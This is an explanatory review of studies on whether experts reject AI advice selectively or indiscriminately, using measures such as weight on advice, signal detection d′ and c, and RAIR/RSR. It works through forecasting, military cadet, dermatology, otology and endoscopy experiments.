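# Expert resistance to AI advice: selective or indiscriminate?

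## How to tell selective from indiscriminate resistance

Expert resistance to AI advice is the tendency of trained professionals to keep their own judgement when a machine recommends a different one. Suppose a dermatologist judges a mole harmless from a photograph, an image classifier labels it malignant, and the dermatologist looks again but keeps the first answer. Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues put dermatologists in this position in 2022, with a classifier that was right on 83% of the images. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed their dataset and nine others. An onlooker learns almost nothing from a single refusal, because the dermatologist may have caught a classifier's mistake or dismissed a correct warning, and might have given the same answer whatever the label.

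Experts resist AI advice selectively if they reject it clearly more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and indiscriminately if they reject it at about the same rate either way. Counting refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Which kind is more common matters because professionals usually make the final decision. AI systems now match or beat specialists at a number of diagnostic and forecasting tasks, yet laws such as the European Union's AI Act still require human oversight of high-stakes uses, partly in the hope that a person will catch the machine's errors. Experts who resist selectively do catch them, while those who resist indiscriminately reject good advice as readily as bad.

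### Answer, advice, answer again

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which psychologists devised to study advice between people. A participant commits to an answer, sees the advice, and then answers again. Because the experimenter knows the correct answer, they can score the first answer, the advice and the final answer separately.

Telling selective from indiscriminate resistance requires knowing what the person answered before seeing the AI's advice. If a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis at the outset and writes down the same one, nobody can tell whether the doctor followed the AI or would have reached that diagnosis anyway. For the same reason, researchers can infer nothing about reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice already agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu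 and colleagues, 2024) excludes these cases by defining reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that their first answer was different.

Comparing only the advice with the final answer can misclassify people. A radiologist who misses a fracture, and then sees an AI miss it too, counts as over-reliant even though the AI didn't change the diagnosis. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten still used this scoring. Twenty of the 22 did collect a first answer. Twenty also used lay participants, often crowd workers with no training in the task, so the best-developed measures come mainly from non-experts.

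With this design, people who have just committed themselves to an answer may defend it harder than they would in ordinary work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues used, at least two weeks passed between a doctor's unaided diagnosis and the same doctor's diagnosis with AI, and some answers would surely have changed in that time without any advice. Competent doctors who look at a case again will tend to correct more errors than they introduce, and this can be mistaken for skill at judging the AI.

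Studies of selectivity also need many cases of wrong advice, which a good AI rarely gives. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a classifier that was right 86% of the time. The researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that the classifier was right on eight and wrong on eight. This produced enough errors to measure, but it also made the classifier no more accurate than chance during the experiment, so a participant who noticed would have been sensible to start ignoring its advice.

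### Weight on advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers usually measure how far people move. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 149 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues replaced the few values outside that range with 0 or 1, whichever was closer.

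A person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally move halfway toward it, giving it a weight of 0.50, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way, which makes their estimates less accurate. A low weight can therefore be evidence that people undervalue advice, but it isn't evidence about whether they can tell good advice from bad.

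Suppose two forecasters each receive ten good pieces of advice and ten bad ones. One moves 60% of the way towards every good piece and ignores every bad one, while the other moves 30% of the way every time. Both have an average weight on advice of 0.30, though the first is close to an ideal filter and the second does not filter at all. In the photograph task, every participant received the same advice of 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. Nobody saw bad advice, so nobody had the chance to be selective. To measure selectivity, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the advice and calculate the weights separately for good and bad advice. The overall share of cases in which people switch after seeing the advice, which Raees and Papangelis found in eight of their 22 studies, does not show selectivity either.

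### Four outcomes and two rates

Selectivity is easiest to see where answers are either right or wrong. In a task with two possible answers, such as biopsy or no biopsy, a disagreement between a person and the AI means that exactly one of them is right. The person then either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
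|---|---|---|
| AI right, person first wrong | useful correction | under-reliance |
| AI wrong, person first right | over-reliance | justified refusal |

Each row gives an adoption rate. The hit rate (H) is how often people adopt the advice in disagreements where it is right, and the false-alarm rate (F) is how often they adopt it in disagreements where it is wrong. The more H exceeds F, the more selective the resistance is.

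The gap between H and F mixes two things, though: how well a person judges the advice, and how willing that person is to take any. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them. The underlying picture is that each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing, that right advice is on average more convincing than wrong advice, and that the person adopts whatever clears a private threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Berger and colleagues use the standard formulas:

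d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An expert who adopts 10% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.28, which is blanket rejection or close to it. An expert who adopts 80% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Whatever the quality of the advice, a positive c means a general leaning towards rejecting it and a negative c means a leaning towards accepting it.

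Schemmer and colleagues proposed another pair of measures that many studies now report:

RAIR = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI right, and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person was first right, the AI wrong, and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

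RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. With only two possible answers, RAIR equals H and RSR equals 1 − F. With more than two, RSR can differ from 1 − F. For example, a physician who suspects pneumonia and an AI that suggests a blood clot may both be wrong. This case counts towards F because the physician disagreed with wrong advice, but it doesn't count towards RSR because the physician's initial answer was also wrong.

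The two denominators count different cases, and either can be very small. Strong experts are seldom wrong at first, so few of their cases count towards RAIR, and a strong AI is seldom wrong, so few count towards RSR. If an expert and an AI are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a hundred cases yield only nine for each ratio. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, therefore reports a participant's ratio only if that participant had at least one eligible case. In one of the datasets Liu reanalysed, 244 non-experts each made 24 judgements about art and received wrong AI advice on five. Participants were right at first on about half of those five, so a typical person's RSR rests on two or three decisions and is mostly noise, although group averages are still informative.

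The art data also show why neither ratio should be reported without the other. The average RSR was 0.67, meaning that people kept two thirds of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong. The average RAIR was 0.31, so they also kept more than two thirds of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They gave way to wrong advice about as often as to right advice, so the RSR alone would have made their judgement look better than it was. Liu also found that participants who did better when the AI was wrong did worse on the 19 cases where it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. One would expect this correlation if people differ mainly in how stubborn they are and only slightly in how well they judge the advice.

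### The pooled figures

Berger and colleagues give the broadest estimate of the two adoption rates. Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and the likelihood that an offender would be rearrested. They collected the data mainly to test a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between a human and an AI. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

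With H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, the two z values are −0.41 and −0.84. Their difference gives a d′ of about 0.43, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of about 0.63. People rejected 66% of the advice that would have corrected them and 80% of the advice that would have misled them, which indicates strong general resistance and weak discrimination. Shown one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side, a person with a d′ of 0.43 would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. There is no agreed cut-off for calling resistance "selective", but a gap of 14 points is far short of the filter that human oversight is supposed to provide.

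Some of the resistance was more reasonable than it looks from the 34% uptake of correct AI advice. The AI systems were right in 77% of all cases, but less often when people disagreed with them, because disagreements tend to arise on harder cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%, so the AI was right in only about 62% of disagreements. A sensible person would go by that figure, but people still switched well below it, in only about 29% of disagreements.

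The pooled rates are little more than a baseline for a question about experts. Only 150 of the 1,229 participants were dermatologists or endoscopists. The datasets also differed greatly in both d′ and c, although high and low performers within them showed no systematic difference. In four of the ten datasets, nobody gave a first answer before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer adoption rates by comparing people who saw the advice with others who did not. They counted any movement away from the advice as zero adoption. This is a fair workaround, but it gives weaker evidence than watching the same person change an answer.

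### What resistance costs

The adoption rates fix how accurate a person will be with AI help, once one knows how accurate each party is alone. If p is the person's unaided accuracy and q the AI's, then

assisted accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts the AI's correction. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

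If a person is right on 70% of 1,000 cases and an AI is right on 85%, with independent errors, both are right on 595, only the person on 105, only the AI on 255, and neither on 45. At the pooled adoption rates, the person keeps their own right answer in 80% of the 105 cases, which is 84, and accepts the AI's right answer in 34% of the 255, which is about 87. Together with the 595, that makes 766 right answers, or 77%.

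| How the person treats opposing advice | H | F | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of it | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Pooled adoption rates | 0.34 | 0.20 | 77% |
| Same d′, no general leaning (c = 0) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Accepts all of it | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| Selects perfectly | 1 | 0 | 95.5% |

So the person gains almost seven points from the advice, but would have gained fifteen by always following it. This would look like a success in a study that compared only assisted with unaided accuracy.

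Trusting the advice more would improve the person's accuracy, but only up to a point. With d′ fixed at 0.43, even the best threshold brings accuracy only just above 85%, and at that threshold the person accepts nearly all the advice and so adds almost nothing to the machine. Raising accuracy further requires judging the advice better. At a d′ of 2, the best threshold would bring accuracy to about 91%.

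Guo and colleagues split such losses by comparing the real person with an ideal one who adopts the same share of opposing advice but always picks the advice most likely to be right. The gap between the two is discrimination loss, and the gap between the ideal person and the best attainable result is reliance loss. In the example, the person adopts about 108 of 360 opposing answers. An ideal judge limited to 108 adoptions would choose only correct ones and reach 81%. Measured against perfect selection, about four points of the loss come from choosing badly and nearly fifteen from adopting too little. Discrimination loss can easily be the larger of the two. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions in which the AI was about as accurate as the lay participants. They found that people took somewhat too much advice, but nearly all the loss came from taking it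 on the wrong questions.

Assuming independent errors overstates how accurate perfect selection can be, because people and machines often get the same hard cases wrong, which leaves fewer errors that either can correct in the other. If the accuracies stay at 70% and 85% but both are wrong on 100 cases in 1,000 instead of 45, perfect selection yields 90% accuracy and the pooled adoption rates yield 76%.

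### When blanket rejection is sensible

If the two accuracies are swapped, so that the expert is right 85% of the time and the AI 70%, rejecting all advice gives 85% accuracy and accepting all of it gives 70%. Adopting advice at the pooled rates gives 83.5%, so an expert who distinguishes good advice from bad only that well would be slightly more accurate without the tool.

The formula implies that listening beats ignoring when H/F is larger than the expert's odds of being right divided by the AI's odds of being right. At the pooled rates, H/F is 1.7. People who discriminate this weakly gain from the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time if their own accuracy is below about 80%, and lose from it if their accuracy is higher. A high c is therefore not a fault in itself. It helps when the AI is less accurate than the expert, and it helps more when the AI's errors are harder to spot.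 Schemmer and colleagues say that in the limiting case, where the AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, a person should always follow an AI that is better on average and never follow one that is worse.

An expert who refuses all advice from an inferior adviser is indiscriminate by definition, but right to refuse. The same refusals become harmful once the adviser improves, and an expert who formed the habit on an early, poor version of a tool may not notice the improvement. This analysis also treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy. It can therefore make sense for a dermatologist to accept a doubtful "malignant" and reject a fairly credible "benign", even though counting right answers would make this look like poor judgement.

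## National security forecasters who gave advice little weight

Experts discounted statistical advice long before anyone called it AI. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of twenty studies that compared skilled practitioners with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently did better. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, report that other clinicians were sceptical of the result and suggested that Meehl was stirring up needless controversy. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies, published in 2000, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the practitioners' experience.

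On average, then, practitioners would have done better by always adopting the formulas' predictions. Such comparisons don't show how practitioners use a prediction when they are given one. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested this by giving people a simple rule for a prediction task. People used the rule less and did worse when they had an incentive for accuracy, but used it more when warned that abandoning it would hurt their performance. Those who had expertise in the subject, or thought they did, used the rule less than others. They also performed worse and were more confident that they had done well.

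This result is indirect evidence about selectivity. Someone who set the rule aside only when it was about to fail would have outperformed everyone who simply followed it. The knowledgeable participants did worse than people who followed it more, so they were probably abandoning it in many cases where it was right.

### Seventy professionals and four questions

In several tasks run by Logg and colleagues, lay people preferred advice from an algorithm. In the photograph task, they gave the same estimate a weight of 0.45 when they believed an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they believed other people had. The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation, and in their fourth experiment they tested whether experts share it.

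The study recruited 70 US national security professionals through email lists, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The professionals were experts by occupation and had no proven record as forecasters. They made forecasts at work more often than the lay group, but averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day). All but three of the professionals were men, and they were on average seven years older than the lay participants, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

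Everyone answered four questions, saw a piece of advice on each, and answered again.

| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the man in the photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | not applicable |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No: it delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December 2016 | 1.55 |
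| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50, the treaty clause for leaving the EU, before 1 July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March 2017 | 0.42 |

The advice on the three forecasts came from the Good Judgment Open, a public tournament in which thousands of people predict world events. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the numbers. Others read that the number for the photograph came from another person and the rest came from the tournament's forecasters. The researchers could honestly use both labels because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

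The professionals moved towards the advice much less than the lay participants did. The gap was 0.60 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the label (0.29). Logg and colleagues report that the professionals gave advice less weight than the 30% or so that is usual in studies of advice.

The professionals also discounted human advice heavily, so aversion to machines can't be the whole explanation. Lay participants gave extra weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave it little or no extra weight. The gap between the groups was therefore wider with the algorithm label, but it existed without the label too. Logg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

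Overconfidence in one's own judgement would explain resistance to both sources. In another of their experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 403 lay people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with only 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people had more confidence in their own estimate than in a stranger's. National security officials seem to share this tendency. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 of them, found that overconfidence was widespread and that two minutes of training significantly reduced it. It is still unclear whether the most overconfident officials also take the least advice.

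### What the discounting cost

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. One squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, once for the event happening and once for it not happening, and adds the two. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. The advice put cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came, so its score was

(0.12 − 1)² + (0.88 − 0)² = 0.774 + 0.774 = 1.55

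Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.50 every time.

Professionals and lay participants ended with similar scores when they believed the advice came from people, but the lay participants did better when both groups believed it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the experts less accurate.

This conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the advice was not very good. Its three scores average 0.68, where lower is better, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.50. A forecaster who began at 50% on all three questions and moved 30% of the way towards each piece of advice would have scored 0.52, slightly worse than by ignoring it. One who began at 70% on Tesla and 50% on the other two, and moved by the same proportion, would have improved from 0.66 to 0.61. The value of the advice therefore depended on people's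 first forecasts, but the published comparison adjusts for familiarity with algorithms and not for the accuracy of those forecasts.

Luck also played a large part, because there were only three events. The sanctions came two days before the deadline. If they had come three days later, in January, the same 12% would have scored 0.03, and the advice as a whole would have averaged 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 that the best forecasters in the original Good Judgment tournament averaged in their first week.

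### Why four questions can't show selectivity

The cyber-sanctions question is the only one on which ignoring the advice should clearly have helped, so a selective forecaster would have given that advice less weight than the rest. But even if the professionals had done so, it would not show that they had spotted a poor forecast, because they might only have felt more expert on the subject. Logg and colleagues chose the two geopolitical questions because they expected the professionals to feel more expert on them than on the questions about a photograph and a car company.

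Only the Brexit question could separate these readings, and it is a poor measure of the weight forecasters gave to advice. The advice was 54%, so close to an even chance that tiny movements produce large weights. Someone who moved from 50% to 52% has a weight on advice of 0.50, the same as someone who started at 50% on the cyber question and moved 19 points.

It is also unclear whether 12% was bad advice. About one in eight of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 12% chance should happen, so a single occurrence doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong. Judging whether a source is unreliable requires many of its forecasts. Some of the professionals may have had specific reasons to think sanctions more likely than the public did, which would have justified their refusal. The experiment can't distinguish them from colleagues who would have refused any number. It is good evidence of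 a general reluctance to take advice (response bias, or c, in signal detection), but almost no evidence about their ability to tell good advice from bad (discrimination).

### Cadets identifying aircraft

An experiment with future army officers did vary the quality of the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) worried that military personnel might follow a faulty system or dismiss a sound one. An example of the second error is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

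The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In each of ten rounds, cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and cadets could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

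In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups failed to follow correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, since they made fewer automation bias errors without being more averse to algorithms. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%), while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

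The researchers randomised whether an adviser was described as "extensively tested" separately from whether its advice was right, so the adviser with that description was right no more often than the other. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment it couldn't help anyone tell right advice from wrong.

The error rates use the wrong denominators for measuring selectivity. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only cases where the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer, but the counts are too large for that. They report 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. If half of that advice was right, the cadets got right advice about 258 times and "rejected" it 229 times. Their first answers can't have been wrong that often, since they had scored 77% in the practice rounds. In most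 of the 229 trials, the cadet must already have given the right answer, received matching advice, and kept the answer. The 44% therefore doesn't measure under-reliance, and the similar rates across groups don't show that the groups were equally averse to AI advice.

The figures for wrong advice are easier to interpret. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for individual differences. But in some of these trials, the participant was already wrong and had nothing to resist.

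A rough calculation suggests that the cadets discriminated between right and wrong advice. Suppose their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. They would then have been wrong at first in about 60 of the 258 trials with right advice, and switched to the right answer in about 29 of them. They would have been right at first in about 200 of the trials with wrong advice, and followed that advice in 20 of them. In those cases, they would have adopted roughly half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice, a far wider gap than the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

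By the same arithmetic, the public, whose practice score of 52% was little better than guessing, would have adopted about 20% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice. That would be worse than adopting advice indiscriminately. More likely, they had improved by the time the advice began, or the split between right and wrong advice was uneven. Either could also change the cadets' figures, so the evidence that the cadets were selective is suggestive at best.

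### Why the two groups might differ

Like the older professionals, the cadets took less advice than the public and treated the human analyst much as they treated the AI (they switched 6.1% and 6.5% of the time). But the aircraft recommendations were right only half the time, so a cadet who was right on 77% of cases alone did well to refuse nearly all of them. Never switching would have avoided automation bias entirely. By contrast, the advice in the forecasting experiment pooled the views of many people, which usually makes it better than one person's guess, though it was mediocre on those three events.

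A second difference is whether participants could check the advice. In the easy rounds, every feature of the aircraft was at least partly visible, and participants had a guide to match it against. A cadet who knew the shapes could see that a recommendation was wrong, whatever their opinion of AI. A forecaster in 2016 could not check whether Britain would invoke Article 50 by the following July. The forecaster had to judge the adviser by its record, but the professionals had only a sentence or two about where the number came from.

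Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than humans. But in the regression, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. Practice accuracy did not predict it either. This counts somewhat against the simpler explanation that the cadets were just better at the task, although five practice rounds measure skill crudely. The West Point difference remained after these adjustments, so something about the cadets mattered that the survey did not capture. It might be training, but the samples also differed by three years and eight countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

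The cadets were also not experts in the sense that the forecasters were. They were students in their early twenties working on a task they had just learned, and they had no long record of professional judgements to defend. Their results are better evidence of what people can do with advice they can check than of how experienced professionals treat machine advice that contradicts their own judgement.

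## Specialists who give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

The West Point cadets could check the advice they received but had no professional record to defend. Specialists who diagnose from medical images can also check the advice, and they have years of practice. A biopsy or a panel of senior colleagues can then establish which diagnosis was right. Several studies have recorded, for each case, the specialist's initial diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, and the specialist's final diagnosis.

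### Dermatologists who rarely moved

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience, mostly through the German professional association's mailing list. Each judged 24 photographs of skin lesions by setting a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). The AI's rating then appeared beside their own, and they could then change their answer. The researchers simulated the AI, told participants it was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images, chosen at random.

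The dermatologists were right on 63.9% of images before seeing the AI's advice and 64.9% after. They would have been right on 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

In 1,384 cases, the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in 139 of them. In another 569, they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they kept the right answer in 487. Liu reanalysed the data by computing the two ratios for each dermatologist and averaging them. On average, the dermatologists took up right advice in about 10% of the first group of cases (a RAIR of 0.100). In the second group, they kept their right answer in about 85% (an RSR of 0.851) and gave it up for wrong advice in about 15%. Taken at face value, this is slightly worse than indiscriminate, because they switched at a higher rate when the advice was wrong (d′ is about −0.2 and c about 1.2).

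### Why the 10% and the 15% are hard to compare

The two percentages come from different images, and those with misleading advice were harder. First answers were right on 51% of them, compared with 67% of the rest. A doctor who is right about a difficult lesion is probably less sure of the diagnosis, and so more likely to change it, whatever they think of the AI.

The scoring also distorts the results. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right from 61 upwards for a malignant lesion and up to 40 for a benign one, and treated everything from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who rates a malignant lesion 62, sees a mistaken "benign" from the AI, and drops to 58 is therefore counted as giving up a right answer. One who starts at 38, sees a correct "malignant", and rises to 58 is counted as refusing the advice, despite moving five times as far. The distortion can also work in the other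 direction, because doctors who start in the undecided middle need only a small change to count as corrected. But those doctors also add to the 1,384 "errors" without having really disagreed with the AI.

Measured by weight on advice, which does not use the cut-offs, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The difference is statistically significant, though both averages round to 0.1, and Küper and colleagues interpret it as a sign that dermatologists could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. But the average seems to include images on which the doctor and the AI already agreed, and those were more common when the AI was right. Some of the difference may therefore come from doctors becoming more certain of an answer they shared with the AI. The evidence is consistent with a d′ slightly above or below zero, but c is clearly high.

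The same dermatologists look much better when judged by the first diagnoses they kept, of which 3,334 were right and 1,788 were wrong. They therefore kept a right answer nearly twice as often as a wrong one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for specialists who diagnosed first and then saw a language agent's suggestion, though individuals differed markedly. Such results are weak evidence of selectivity, because any doctor who is right more often than wrong would produce them by never changing an answer.

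### Dermatologists and lay people compared

The lay art judges in Liu's reanalysis (RAIR 0.306, RSR 0.666) switched to the AI's answer 31% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. For the dermatologists, the figures were 10% and 15%. Neither group shows any sign of telling right advice from wrong. The dermatologists' uptake was lower than the art judges' by two thirds for right advice and by a little over half for wrong advice.

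Küper and colleagues suggest that expertise makes doctors more critical of advice, that the stakes make them more cautious, and that they trusted the AI less than the lay group did. Lower trust and greater caution fit the results better than sharper criticism does, because sharper criticism should have widened the gap between the two adoption rates. The tasks and the people differed in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of expertise.

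Differences among the dermatologists follow the same pattern. Those with more years of practice had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, so they accepted less of both the right and the wrong advice. Those who trusted the AI more showed the reverse. This is the pattern expected if people differ in how much advice they accept rather than in how well they judge it. Experience was also not associated with unaided accuracy, which was 64.1% for dermatologists with more than five years in the field and 63.5% for those with less.

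Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Ten of them examined whether expertise affects how far clinicians follow the AI. Five found that experts follow it less than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies in the review found experts less likely to follow incorrect advice, but this does not by itself show that they were selective. The dermatologists also followed incorrect advice less often than the art judges did, and they missed corrections as a result.

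### Ear specialists by rank

Clinicians in a Korean study were much more willing to change their diagnoses. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 endoscope images of eardrums to three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents. The clinicians mainly had to decide whether each image showed chronic otitis media (a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. They read all the images unaided, then again three months later with the AI's answer in view. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

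| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaided | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Opposing AI diagnoses accepted | 50 of 76 (65.8%) | 157 of 187 (84.0%) | 188 of 236 (79.7%) |
| Rejections that ended in a right diagnosis | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Right opposing advice accepted | 76–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
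| Wrong opposing advice accepted | 13–15% | 20–26% | 36–53% |

The professors rejected opposing advice about twice as often as the senior residents, but about the same share of each group's rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. Across all ranks, 33 of 104 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis, including 8 of the junior residents' 48.

Rejecting the AI's advice can lead to a correct diagnosis only if the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in at most 20% of its disagreements with the professors, 13% with the senior residents and 11% with the junior residents, so random rejections would have led to a correct diagnosis no more often than that. The professors did at least twice as well as chance and the senior residents more than three times as well, while the junior residents did only somewhat better.

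The last two rows of the table follow from the published counts. When a clinician ended up right, the AI was right if the clinician had accepted its answer and wrong if the clinician had rejected it. When a clinician rejected the AI's answer and ended up wrong, the AI could have been right or wrong, because there were three possible answers. But the AI erred on only five images, so each clinician saw at most five wrong answers. Together with the counts, this limits the rates to the ranges shown. The rates imply a d′ of 1.7 to 1.9 for the professors and 1.9 to 2.4 for the senior residents, far above the 0.43 that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets. For the junior residents, d′ is between 0.8 and 1.4.

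The professors and the senior residents were about equally good at spotting the AI's mistakes. The main difference was that the professors needed more persuading to follow its advice. Because the AI was so accurate, this meant they rejected more correct advice, and they went from almost 14 points ahead of the senior residents to 4 points behind.

These estimates rest on very little wrong advice. The professors accepted only two wrong answers, and a single different decision would have moved their 42% by about four points. All the wrong advice came from the same five images, so one glaring error by the AI could account for much of the apparent skill. Yi and colleagues had also discarded every image on which their two annotating otologists disagreed, so the remaining images were probably clearer, which makes a mistaken AI diagnosis easier to see.

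The three-month gap between sessions is a further problem, because diagnoses change over three months even without an AI. The clinicians abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between readings. They also suggest that automation bias may explain why professors made more false diagnoses of fluid in the second session, but the counts don't support that. The professors abandoned 15 correct diagnoses between the sessions, and the AI was also correct in at least 11 of those cases, so in those cases they were moving away from its advice. The residents had three more months of training, which may have produced some of the corrections attributed to the AI in the table.

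### Experts and Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how four experts and 18 less experienced endoscopists judged videos of it with and without an AI that marked suspicious tissue with a heat map. They report that the experts were significantly more likely than the others to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI was right (p = 0.042), and they give algorithm aversion as the probable cause.

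That result rests on 11 decisions. When the AI was right, five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, as were six of the non-experts' 76. A standard chi-squared test on these counts reproduces the published p-value, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.06. Aversion to advice is also an odd name for these decisions, because in each one the doctor dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI had also given.

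When the AI was correct, most of the doctors' final errors came from those who started with a wrong diagnosis and stayed wrong. With these errors included, experts and non-experts no longer differ. Experts ended up wrong in 46 of the 240 cases where the AI was correct, and non-experts in 119 of 640, both about 19%.

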